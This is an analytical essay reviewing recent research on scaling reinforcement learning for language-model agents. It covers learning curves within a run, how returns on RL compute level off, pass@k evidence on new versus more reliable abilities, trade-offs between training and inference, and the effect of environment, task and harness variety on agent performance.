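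The curve is hard to compare with Ord's inference slopes because it uses elapsed time instead of compute. In the same hour, one model may write far more tokens than another, and an agent waiting for a test uses hardly any model compute. Faster chips would lower tmid even if the model learned nothing more from each attempt. Service failures also affect the results. GPT-5.4 had many more interruptions than GPT-5.5, especially after the first six hours. The researchers count interruptions as part of real use, but interruptions reveal little about the model's ability to learn.

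### One long run against six restarts

A rising curve of best scores is not enough to show that an agent is learning, because the best score so far can never fall and can rise through luck alone. In one game during development, an agent made 311 submissions with an average score of 484 and a best score of 1,501.

To check this, Zhu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 12 hours on each of 17 tasks. In one condition it worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the other it had six separate two-hour attempts, each starting from scratch, and only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1.

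So the agent gained more from building on its own work than from making repeated separate attempts. Some of the 6.9-point difference may come from having more than two hours to finish a large piece of work, rather than from learning from feedback. The test also covers only one model and 17 tasks. Still, the result agrees with Ord's finding that adding parallel agents helps less than letting one agent think for longer.

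In another experiment, notes evidently didn't fully replace memory, as Patel would expect. Opus 4.8 could keep notes and files outside its context, but on 42 tasks it still scored 5.8 points higher after two hours with a context of a million tokens than with 200,000. The gap narrowed slightly, to 4.4 points, after 12 hours.

### Newer models learn faster within a run

Zhu and colleagues also compared models released since September 2025. A newer model might score higher just because it knows more at the start, so they chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, around 7 points on average. They then measured how much each model gained in two hours.

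This gain grew about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, which would be one doubling every 74 days. The trend through the two leading models at each date is slower, with the gain doubling about every three months. This growth can't continue for long on these tasks because the scores have a maximum. Models with similar first attempts may also differ in knowledge, since a newer model may know things that become useful only after it has seen some feedback.

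Later models turn a larger share of their submissions into improvements, so their gains don't come only from submitting more often. Because the weights stay fixed during a run, the models must have acquired most of this ability before release. This is good evidence for the optimists in Patel's essay, who expect more training to produce models that learn quickly in use. But Zhu and colleagues don't separate the contribution of RL from that of pretraining or other changes.

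Because its weights are fixed, the agent also starts from nothing on its next run unless someone keeps its files. If 100 customers ask for similar work, the agent may have to learn the same lessons 100 times, each time at the cost of a long run, and Patel wants to end this waste.

However, *EdgeBench* doesn't show whether models could learn from the kinds of work he has in mind. The researchers deliberately chose tasks with rich feedback and left out those that mainly test the use of a graphical interface. They based many of the tasks on real data and professional work, but each runs in a sandbox that can be reset, with a judge that may give feedback hundreds of times a day. A lab could use tasks like these for ordinary RL. A trial lawyer, by contrast, gets one verdict, perhaps after a year, and often no explanation of which argument mattered.

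## How much capability each tenfold increase in compute buys

Ord's estimate of the RL slope relies on two OpenAI training curves. Several research groups have since run controlled experiments and published the details, mostly with small models and mathematics problems. In these experiments, the gain from a tenfold increase in RL compute depends on when in the run it occurs. An early increase can produce most of the run's total improvement, while a late one produces almost none.

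### An S-curve for RL compute

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on such experiments (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. A typical run used 64 chips to generate rollouts and 16 to update the weights. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek used the same number on RL for R1-Zero, an early version of R1, though with a much larger model and older chips. That was 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute.

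Every 100 updates, the researchers tested the model on 1,000 problems they had kept out of training. They describe the results with the formula

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (Cmid ÷ C)^B)

This has the same form as the *EdgeBench* curve, but it replaces running time with C, the GPU-hours of RL, and adds a starting pass rate, R₀. A is the performance ceiling, Cmid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B again sets the steepness.

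Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first half of the longest run, and it predicted the second half closely, with a ceiling of 64.5%. When they fitted a power law, the usual formula for pretraining, to the same data, it put the ceiling at 100%, which was clearly wrong.

The table uses their fitted values to calculate the share of the total gain a run has made at each point. Batch size is the number of rollouts used for each update, and the right-hand column describes the 100,000-hour run.

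| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Batch size 768, ceiling 61.0% | Batch size 2,048, ceiling 64.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 39% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 46% |
| 20,000 | 98% | 74% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 99.95% |

With the larger batch size, going from 2,000 to 20,000 hours yields about two thirds of the total gain. Going from 100,000 to a million hours, far beyond any run in the study, would yield about 2% of it, which is less than 1.5 percentage points on the test problems, whatever the starting score.

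OpenAI's curve for o1 and o3 stayed close to a straight line over four tenfold increases in compute, whereas nearly all of the gain under this formula falls within two. One likely reason is that the formula assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, so a longer run only repeats the same 53,000 problems. OpenAI could add problems and improve its methods between o1 and o3. If that is the reason, the ceiling depends partly on the problem set, and a developer who kept adding good tasks might reach it later.

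The curve also depends on the kind of task. Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and code together. By their fitted values, the tenfold increase in compute that helped most produced about 83% of the total gain in mathematics but only 56% in coding. They leave RL with tools and many turns, which realistic environments need, to future work.

### What raises the ceiling

Three changes to the standard run raised the ceiling by more than the margin of error, which is about two percentage points.

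| Change | Ceiling | GPU-hours to reach half of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| Larger batches (768 to 2,048 rollouts) | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| Longer answers (14,000 to 32,000 tokens) | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 |

Larger batches and longer answers made training much slower at first, so a developer who compared short runs would have rejected them. Of the three changes, the larger model was the best use of compute. It passed the small model's final score with a sixth of the RL compute, which suggests that pretraining a better model also makes later RL more productive.

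The gain from longer answers comes partly from RL and partly from inference compute, because the trained model also writes more each time someone uses it. The same may be true of OpenAI's curve for o1.

Most other choices, such as how the method averages the tokens in a batch, how it scales advantages, and whether it penalises long answers, mainly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling. Training was also much faster when the rollout machines received new weights as soon as these were ready, instead of waiting for a whole round of updates.

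Some choices are harder to classify. In early tests, calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and changing the loss function (the formula that turns advantages into weight updates) also raised it a lot. Khatri and colleagues then combined all the best choices into one method and reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 hours. No single reversal moved the ceiling by more than the margin of error. So a change that adds nine points to a fragile method can add almost nothing to a robust one. If the leading labs already have robust methods, they probably have less to gain from more adjustments like these than from better models or tasks.

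### How to divide a fixed RL budget

A tenfold larger budget can pay for more problems, more attempts at each problem, or more updates. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, spent about 120,000 GPU-hours comparing these options with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, again on mathematics. They measure the budget in rollouts:

total rollouts = problems per batch × rollouts per problem × number of updates

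With 32 problems per batch, for example, about a million rollouts is enough for 4,096 updates with 8 rollouts per problem, or 64 updates with 512 rollouts per problem.

With a small budget, few rollouts per problem and many updates worked best. These runs improved quickly but levelled off early. As the budget grew, the best number of rollouts per problem rose, reaching about 512 on easy problems, where 2,048 did no better. The number of problems per batch mattered less. On easy problems, changing it moved the score by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for changing the number of rollouts.

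Cheng and colleagues think more rollouts help because problems interfere with each other during training. An update that helps with one problem can make the model worse at another, and some problems the model could solve at the start ended up with pass rates near zero. Larger groups of rollouts spread the improvement more evenly across problems.

Khatri and colleagues found that the number of rollouts per problem had almost no effect, but they tested only 8 to 32 rollouts and kept the batch size fixed. Their result is compatible with the one in *IsoCompute Playbook*, which tested a larger range and is therefore more useful to a lab with a big budget.

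On easy problems, more rollouts mainly raised the share that the model solved in all four of four attempts. On hard problems, which the base model solved at most about 6% of the time, they mainly raised the share solved at least once in four attempts. But on hard problems, very large groups of rollouts wasted much of the compute on problems the model never solved. With only 500 training problems to repeat instead of 6,000, the best number of rollouts stopped rising at 256, and 512 led to overfitting.

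Wilhelm and Kao also count the compute used for grading, and find that the best split depends on the grader and on the measure of success. With simple rule-based grading, the runs with the highest training scores spent about 72% of the compute on weight updates. When a second model graded the reasoning steps, that share fell to about 44%, partly because the grading model used some of the compute. The runs rated highest by a separate judge of reasoning quality used fewer updates than the runs that scored highest on the test of final answers.

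These differences are between small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and they barely affected accuracy. The best setting for each type of grading scored between 69.8% and 71.4% on two mathematics tests, a difference of eight questions out of 500 in total. Wilhelm and Kao also proposed using small trial runs to choose a split, but in new runs the splits chosen this way did not beat a single default setting. Their experiments give developers a good reason to record where RL compute goes, but are only weak evidence for any particular split.

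### New abilities or more reliable ones

The scores so far come from one attempt at each problem, or an average over a few. They can rise because a model has learned to solve new problems, or because it now solves more consistently what it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a problem has a pass rate of p and the attempts are independent, its chance of counting as solved is

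1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose half the problems in a test are easy and half are hard. Before RL, a model solves the easy ones 20% of the time and the hard ones 1%. After RL, it solves the easy ones 80% of the time and the hard ones 0.1%.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Pass@k before RL | Pass@k after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 40% |
| 8 | 45% | 50% |
| 64 | 74% | 53% |
| 256 | 96% | 61% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model does almost four times as well as it did before training, but with 64 attempts it does much worse. It now solves the easy half of the problems reliably but rarely finds the already rare solutions to the hard half. Both models would reach 100% with unlimited attempts, so a low pass@256 shows that successes are rare but can't prove that they are impossible.

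Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, using models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

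A base model given hundreds of attempts may guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The coding results looked much the same, and guessing is very unlikely to pass a set of coding tests.

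Newer work supports this, at least for short training runs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got right only after RL. The base model could also solve all 29 when given up to 64 attempts at each. Much of the gain from short training came from formatting answers correctly, and longer training added a modest improvement in reasoning.

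Even if RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, that is very valuable for work such as strategy memos, where a high pass@256 is of little use because nobody can easily pick out the best attempt. RL also still had plenty of room to improve reliability in Yue and colleagues' results, because the trained models' pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base models' pass@256.

### Getting past the base model

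GRPO can't learn from a group of rollouts that all fail, which helps explain why ordinary RL rarely extends what a model can solve. Larger groups are one remedy. At a pass rate of 0.1%, a group of eight rollouts contains at least one success less than 1% of the time, while a group of 512 does about 40% of the time.

Another option is to show the model a few solutions. In each of three rounds, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave the model 256 attempts at every problem, trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond its limit, and continued with GRPO. Averaged over five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The improvement is large for so few examples, but the teacher supplied solutions the model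 hadn't found, so it isn't evidence that RL alone adds abilities. Yue and colleagues had also found that training on a stronger model's solutions raised the whole pass@k curve.

Longer training may also help, a possibility that Yue and colleagues left open. According to Khatri and colleagues, the earlier ProRL study trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 updates and 16,000 GPU-hours, and found solution strategies the base model lacked.

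The evidence closest to realistic environments comes from search tasks, in which a model looks things up over several turns. In *KARL* (2026), the data company Databricks trained an open model, GLM 4.5 Air, to answer questions from large document collections. One task was to write biomedical reports, graded by how many of the required facts they contained. The best score out of k attempts rose with each of three rounds of RL, for every k tested. In another task, the researchers left out of training the questions that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. After RL, the model succeeded at least once on 37.2% of them.

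Sixteen attempts are too few to show new abilities, though the paper presents this result as direct evidence of them. A model with a 2% pass rate on a question has a 72% chance of failing all 16 attempts, so some of these questions would have moved out of the "unsolved" group by luck alone. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, many base models overtook the trained ones only after more than 16 attempts.

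Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used up to 64 attempts and also varied how many searches the model could make in each. The number of searches matters because some questions need more than one step. To find the nationality of a film's director, the model first has to find out who directed the film, and repeating single-search attempts can't replace the second search. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions and tested it on 100 questions of each kind, with up to five searches per attempt.

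| Kind of question | Solved by base model | Solved after RL | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the last kind of question, the base model was slightly ahead with one attempt (36.3% against 33.5%), but the trained model pulled ahead as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues found the reverse. The counts here are small, though. If RL made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would still occur about 22% of the time. Pooling both kinds of search question gives 10 to 2, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

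A comparison with imitation provides stronger evidence. The same base model, trained on expert solutions to the same 200 questions, solved only 73 of the dependent-search questions. The RL-trained model solved nine that the imitation-trained model missed, and missed one that the imitation-trained model solved. The imitation-trained model also varied its searches much less. In 64 attempts at each question, it used about 15 different search sequences, compared with about 40 for the base model and 46 for the RL-trained model.

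Zhai and colleagues call the result an expansion of what the model can do, but they think RL shifted the model towards search strategies it already had, favouring those that more often led to a right answer. Neither the base model nor the RL-trained one gained much from more than two searches. So the disagreement with Yue and colleagues is partly about what counts as a new ability. A model that combines familiar steps reliably enough to finish a longer task has gained something useful, even if it could already do each step.

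### Exchange rates between training and inference

A developer can raise a score with more training or more inference, so it helps to know how much inference a given amount of training replaces. The oldest estimates favour training. In Andy Jones's 2021 work on board games and Epoch AI's 2023 analysis, which Ord used for his forecast, a tenfold increase in training is worth about 32 times more inference. The equivalent figure for RL in the o1 charts is about three times. The older figures predate reasoning models, so they may be a poor guide to RL on language models.

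*KARL* more recently measured the effect of varying both RL and the number of attempts. After three rounds of RL on the biomedical task, one attempt scored as well as the base model's best of eight, and the best of two attempts beat the base model's best of 16. For a user who could identify the best attempt, RL therefore replaced about seven of every eight attempts. The paper's chart shows results by round of RL, not by compute, so it doesn't show how many attempts a further tenfold increase in RL compute would replace.

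Users often can't identify the best attempt, so the Databricks researchers also had the model read all its answers and write a combined one. The table gives average scores over six search tasks for a version of the model trained on two of them.

| Model | Attempts combined | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 1 | 52.6 |
| After RL | 1 | 58.9 |
| After RL | 3 | 64.1 |
| After RL | 10 | 67.5 |
| After RL | 20 | 68.1 |

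RL added 6.3 points, and combining 10 attempts added another 8.6. Going from 10 to 20 attempts added only 0.6. When both models had 20 attempts, the trained model still led by 1.9 to 5.9 points, depending on the task, so extra inference did not make RL unnecessary. RL also reduced the compute used per attempt, because the model learned to search more efficiently. R1's answers, by contrast, grew much longer during training.

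There is also a theoretical reason to train first and add attempts later. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, analyses a simple model in which some problems are inherently harder than others. With enough attempts, the share of problems that remain unsolved falls roughly as

failure rate ∝ k^(−b)

A tenfold increase in attempts then divides the failure rate by 10^b, which is about 2 if b is 0.3 and 10 if b is 1. In Levi's model, training raises b until it reaches a limit set by the hardest problems. A developer should therefore spend compute on training while b is rising and on attempts once b levels off. After that, more training still lowers the failure rate, but it no longer makes each extra attempt more effective.

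Yue and colleagues' results appear to contradict this, because their trained models gained less from extra attempts than the base models did. This is probably because Levi studies a different kind of training. His model adjusts a single linear layer to fit more and more examples, and he assumes a perfect checker recognises every success. The model leaves out the way RL can make attempts more alike. Levi tested its predictions in simulations, on image labels and on a small mathematics task, but not on RL. His rule probably applies best to training that keeps attempts varied, as RL did in Zhai and colleagues' search tasks.

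The leading labs now use far more inference on a single problem than any of these experiments did. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped create its reasoning models, discussed one case in *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026). OpenAI had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, with 10,000 agents that used 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. Each agent used an average of 13 million tokens. One agent working at the same speed would have needed about 100 years. Brown accepts that parallel agents are less efficient because nobody can wait years for an answer. He added that the science of scaling to this many agents is still not very good.

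The agents ran on an unreleased model, so the result also depends on whatever RL training that model received. Running earlier checkpoints from the model's RL training with the same 130 billion tokens would show how much of the success came from RL and how much from inference.

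## Whether more varied environments raise the return on training

Performance in Khatri and colleagues' RL runs levelled off as the model trained on the same 53,000 mathematics problems. They could have spent more compute on further attempts at those problems, new problems of the same kind, or new environments. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that people call all three "environment scaling", which makes results hard to compare. Two studies from October 2026 vary them separately, and both find that variety matters more as budgets grow, but only one used RL. The other trained models to imitate successful demonstrations.

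### Environments, tasks and rollouts

*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained open models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, mostly using GRPO. The models used tools to solve mathematics problems, repair software, navigate websites and operate everyday apps.

In the main experiment, the model solves mathematics problems by writing Python code. Each problem is a task, and each version of the Python tool is an environment. One version keeps variables between turns, another clears them, and a third cuts off its output after 200 characters. The researchers varied the number of environments, tasks or rollouts one at a time, each by a factor of 32. They held the other two fixed, using 256 environments, 10,240 tasks, or 8 rollouts per task-environment pair.

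Every run in the environment and task comparisons used about two million rollouts and 1,000 updates, so any gain from more environments can't come from more training. The model visited each environment 32,000 times when there were 8 and 1,000 times when there were 256. Only the rollout comparison used more compute.

He and colleagues convert the success rate into a loss, L = −ln(success rate), which is about 1.2 at 30% success and 1.0 at 37%. For the 8-billion-parameter model they fit

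L = L∞ + a × E^(−0.41) + b × T^(−0.26) + c × R^(−0.11) + a correction

E, T and R are the numbers of environments, tasks and rollouts per pairing. L∞ is the loss that remains however much data the developer adds, and a, b and c set the size of each term. Using ten times as many environments multiplies the environment term by 10^(−0.41), or about 0.39.

| What grows | Exponent | Share of its term left after tenfold growth | Growth needed to halve the term |
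|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 39% | 5.4 times |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 55% | 14 times |
| Rollouts per pairing | 0.11 | 78% | 545 times |

Each term shrinks only when its own quantity grows. If a developer adds only rollouts, the environment and task terms stay the same and set a minimum for the loss. This would help explain why the gains from RL on a fixed set of problems level off.

The correction accounts for how environments and tasks affect each other. In a grid of runs that varied the number of each, adding tasks brought almost no gain when there were few environments. He and colleagues conclude that environment variety has to come first. The evidence for that order is the grid of measured scores, because the correction depends only on the product of the two numbers and would be the same if they were swapped.

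They also compared two runs of the same model that used the same number of rollout tokens and the same compute for updates but divided the data differently. The success rates differed by 14 percentage points. The grader may also have given partial credit more often in one run than in the other, so variety may not explain the whole gap.

### Some figures that don't fit

The exponents were in the same order in all 21 combinations of model, training method and kind of task, but some of the paper's success rates are hard to reconcile with the size of the exponents. The researchers report how steeply the loss fell from each number of environments tested to the next. Those slopes imply that a model that succeeds 31.2% of the time with 256 environments would succeed about 14% of the time with 64. In the runs the researchers used to choose their settings, the model succeeded 28.1% of the time with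 64.

Those preliminary runs don't clearly support the ordering either. Quadrupling the number of environments to reach the chosen setting added 3.1 points, while doing the same for tasks added 3.0 and for rollouts 5.2. The preliminary runs may have differed from the main ones in some other way, but the exact exponents still deserve less confidence than their narrow error margins suggest.

### New worlds or new versions of the same one

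The mathematics experiment has only one "world", a Python tool, so its 0.41 measures the value of different versions of that tool. For other kinds of work, He and colleagues distinguish a new world, such as another code repository, app or website, from a new structure within the same world. In software repair, a new structure might be a different format for test results or a different way to edit files. A new bug in the same repository with the same tools counts only as a new task.

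To compare the two, they replaced structures with worlds while keeping the number of environments at 64 and holding compute and the number of tasks constant. The table gives success rates, which for software and apps come from worlds the model hadn't seen in training.

| Worlds × structures in each | Software repair | Apps | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 64 | 18.0% | 28.1% | 24.0% |
| 2 × 32 | 22.4% | 32.8% | 28.5% |
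| 4 × 16 | 25.2% | 35.6% | 31.3% |
| 8 × 8 | 26.1% | 36.5% | not tested |

The model learned more from eight repositories with eight versions each than from one repository with 64 versions. This is the strongest evidence in the paper because it does not depend on a fitted curve. The last doubling of worlds added only 0.9 points for software and apps, perhaps partly because it also halved the number of structures in each world.

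The researchers estimate from these runs an exponent of 0.44 for worlds and 0.28 for structures. A tenfold increase in each would leave 36% of the world term and 52% of the structure term. The structure exponent is close to the 0.24 to 0.27 they found for tasks, so outside mathematics the advantage of environments over tasks comes mainly from new worlds. Changing only the starting content, such as the data in an otherwise identical environment, had an exponent of just 0.07.

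New worlds are also the hardest to get. The software experiments had 11 training repositories in total, so the 0.44 may not hold for hundreds or thousands of worlds. Training on 500 slightly different versions of one office application probably won't help as much as training on 500 different applications.

### A recipe for dividing the budget

He and colleagues use their formula to calculate how to divide a larger compute budget. With ten times as much compute, a developer should use about 2.2 times as many environments, 1.9 times as many tasks, 1.3 times as many rollouts per pairing and a model 1.8 times as large.

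They tested the recipe on a 14-billion-parameter model, with a budget four times the largest they had used to fit the recipe. The model reached 51.3%, close to the predicted 51.7%. A run with the same budget that put nearly everything into rollouts reached 42.9%, and one that split its data budget equally between environments, tasks and rollouts reached 47.3%. They estimate that the recipe is 1.7 times as compute-efficient as the rollout-heavy approach and 1.4 times as efficient as the equal split. With small budgets, all three scored within about a point of each other.

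The 1.7 is a gain over a weak alternative, because the rollout-heavy approach keeps the numbers of environments and tasks small and fixed. The recipe's growth rates also don't follow from its stated assumptions. He and colleagues treat total cost as a sum with a fixed price for each unit. If the budget grows 32-fold and nothing in it grows more than 3.2-fold, as the recipe prescribes, most of the budget remains unspent. In their derivation, a quantity with a smaller exponent should grow faster, but in the recipe it grows more slowly. The measured scores are still good evidence that a balanced mix beats the rollout-heavy approach, but they don't establish the growth rates.

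Prices could also change the best mix. Generating an environment cost about $4.10 and a task $0.18, so He and colleagues recommend buying tasks before structures within an existing world. New worlds remain the best purchase until one costs about $40, though the researchers think a repository with working tools and tests might well cost more. Barber and Denain's sources quoted $200 to $2,000 for a single task. But the $40 limit comes from small training runs, and if the Mechanize founders are right, a lab that spends far more compute on each environment can afford to pay far more for it.

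### Apple's synthetic apps

*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple, 2026) studied variety on a larger scale. Its pipeline, SynthAPI, uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to invent apps and write their code. For a shopping app, the model lists what a user might do, such as return an order, then writes the database structure and the functions that the agent can use as tools to read or change the database.

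For each task, the model writes an instruction, such as "Buy a red mug," and a program that checks whether the agent succeeded. It then fills the starting database with what the task needs (here, a red mug and a customer account) and adds irrelevant records to make the search harder. Finally, it writes a solution, and the pipeline keeps the task only if the checker rejects the starting database and accepts the database after the solution runs.

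The researchers generated 64 apps with 10,472 tools, and 458,752 tasks. They trained 849 models on different selections of this material, with

number of tasks = apps × instructions per app × databases per instruction

The tests covered AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, and four new SynthAPI apps. The combined score uses a scale where 0 is the untrained model's result on each test and 1 is the best result of any trained model on that test.

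With up to 512 tasks, drawing them all from 8 apps worked best. From 4,096 tasks onwards, 64 apps were clearly better. The best number of databases per instruction also rose with the number of tasks, from one to two, and then to four beyond 4,096 tasks. At that point, the model learned more from a new database for an existing instruction than from a new instruction. More irrelevant data also helped, mostly when there were many tasks.

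Even 1,024 tasks per app used only about half of a typical app's tools, so the models still had new things to do in the 8 apps. Szot and colleagues suggest that concentrated practice brings quicker gains at first. This may also explain an apparent conflict with He and colleagues, who found that tasks helped little without enough environments. He and colleagues' model trained in each environment at least 1,000 times, while a SynthAPI model with 512 tasks from 64 apps trained in each app only eight times.

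### A ceiling that depends on variety

Szot and colleagues describe the results with the formula

score = σ(c₀ + c₁ × log₂(apps × databases × data level)) × σ(b₀ + b₁ × log₂(instructions per app))^ν

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the data level measures the amount of irrelevant data. The first factor is a performance ceiling. The second is how much of that ceiling the model has reached. More instructions bring the model closer to the ceiling, but only more variety or more complex data raises it.

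For the 9-billion-parameter model, with one database per instruction and a moderate amount of irrelevant data, the fitted values put the ceiling at 0.67 for 8 apps and 0.80 for 64. They give these scores for equal numbers of tasks:

| Total tasks | 8 apps | 64 apps |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 4,096 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| 8,192 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

With 8 apps, doubling the number of tasks from 4,096 to 8,192 adds almost nothing. A developer who tested only 512 tasks would have chosen the wrong mix for a large run, just as Khatri and colleagues' short runs made settings with a low performance ceiling look best.

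The researchers fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict the results of the quarter of runs with the most compute, which used up to 16 times more than the smaller ones. The average error was 0.0285 on the 0-to-1 scale, against 0.1706 for a formula that counts only tasks. The comparison slightly favors the first formula, because the experiment deliberately varied the mix, and a formula that counts only tasks can't capture the effects of that. Still, an error below 0.03 is small enough for the formula to help plan much larger runs.

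The formula multiplies the number of apps, the number of databases and the data level, so by construction, doubling any one of them has the same effect on the ceiling. If that is roughly right, developers should start by adding databases, which are presumably much cheaper than new apps.

Other data provide some support. The researchers repeated the comparison with SimSAT, an existing set of synthetic tasks from 50 apps. With up to 512 tasks, training on 8 or 16 apps beat training on 32, but with 1,024 tasks, 32 apps beat 16.

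### Learning from demonstrations instead of RL

Szot and colleagues trained all 849 models by imitation rather than RL. They had another model, GLM-5.2, attempt each task up to four times, then trained their models to reproduce the reasoning and actions from its first successful attempt. They note that SynthAPI's checkers would also work for RL, but that an RL run for every mix would have cost too much.

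The best mix of environments could depend on whether the model learns by imitation or by RL. An imitating model can learn from a demonstration of a task it would never have solved itself, while a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Unfamiliar apps and databases full of irrelevant records could therefore help in imitation but waste compute early in RL, when the model fails most of the time. Variety might also matter more in RL, because a model that finds its own solutions can pick up tricks that work in only one environment. SynthAPI is good evidence that variety makes training data more useful, but it doesn't show how many apps a lab should use in an RL run.

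*EnvFactory* (2026), a smaller study, trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on demonstrations and then by RL. Scores rose when the number of environments increased from 50 to 75, and rose again from 75 to 85. The paper describes the smaller second gain as diminishing returns, but the second step added only 10 environments, while the first added 25.

### Changing the software around the model

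A cheaper way to add variety is to keep the same tasks and change the harness, the program that carries out the model's actions. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) divided a harness into five parts: the opening instructions, the tools' names and formats, the format of results, the handling of long histories, and the required working procedure. Three versions of each part gave 243 possible harnesses, from which they chose 18 so that every version appeared six times and every pair of versions from different parts appeared twice.

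They then ran RL on the same office-style tasks with equal budgets. The table shows a 4-billion-parameter model's average success rate on three benchmarks. The model was tested both with 18 new combinations of the same parts and with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which it had never used in training.

| Harnesses in training | New combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| One, the plainest | 31.1% | 28.6% |
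| One, the best of the four tested | 35.8% | 36.1% |
| 18 varied | 40.9% | 37.2% |

Training on varied harnesses raised scores in Claude Code by 8.6 points compared with training on the plainest harness, but by only 1.1 points compared with the best single harness. That harness used a more complicated version of every part, including decoy tools and a required planning step, so some of the apparent benefit of variety may come from practice with a more demanding harness. On new combinations of harness parts, variety still added 5.1 points over the best single harness. In a separate test, a larger model with 30 billion parameters lost only 0.2 points on the plain harness.

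With the same budget, training on all 243 harnesses did worse than training on a balanced set of 18, even though the 243 included the ones used in the test. The run had room for about 4,800 pairings of a task with a harness, or roughly 270 for each of 18 harnesses but only 20 for each of 243. As in SynthAPI, variety seems to help only when the model gets enough practice with each variant. Training on 18 random harnesses also did worse than training on the balanced set.

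Other experiments confirm that skills can be tied to one harness. In *CoTrace* (2026), models trained with an adapted harness lost most of their gains on command-line tasks when they used the original one. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) reports that training with one harness raised scores in two unfamiliar ones by 3.3 and 4.6 points, while training with all three raised them by 9.5 and 20.3. The larger gains partly reflect direct practice with those two harnesses. *Harness-S* (2026) found that simply mixing harnesses during GRPO transferred less well than a method that uses alternative harnesses for tasks the model fails with its usual one.

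### When environments interfere with each other

More environments can also make a model worse. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, built a pool of 200 environments that a model has to understand from images. As they added types of environment at a fixed compute budget, performance sometimes rose and sometimes fell. They also compared one model trained on a mixture of environments with separate models trained on each. With images, the separate models averaged 48.4 and the mixed model averaged 43.2. When they replaced the images with text and changed nothing else, the drop was smaller, from 70.4 to 69.5.

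The researchers found that updates from different image environments more often changed the weights in opposite directions. They then selected 30 environments that covered many abilities with little repetition or conflict, and training on these produced a better model than training on the full 200. Computer-use training may face the same conflicts, since models there work largely from screenshots. However, the researchers used small models, and a larger model might have room to learn conflicting skills together.

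*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports RL results for a production model from NVIDIA. Training in one environment at a time badly damaged the model's performance on other benchmarks, while training on 21 environments together gave steady gains. For a general-purpose model, variety may be worth having just to prevent such losses, even if it doesn't raise the best score on any one task.

### Whether this holds for frontier models

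The main experiments by He and colleagues use models of up to 14 billion parameters, and SynthAPI's use models of up to 27 billion. In He and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the environment exponent rises slightly with model size, from 0.38 to 0.41 to 0.43, though the error margins overlap. These results don't suggest that variety becomes less valuable as models grow.

The SynthAPI results are less encouraging. Szot and colleagues trained models on 32,768 tasks, using two mixes. One had 32 apps and a single database per instruction, and the other had 64 apps, four databases per instruction and more irrelevant data. The table shows how many points the more varied mix added on three outside benchmarks.

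| Benchmark | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (harder tasks) | 6.6 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| BFCL | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| ASTRA-Bench | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Average | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

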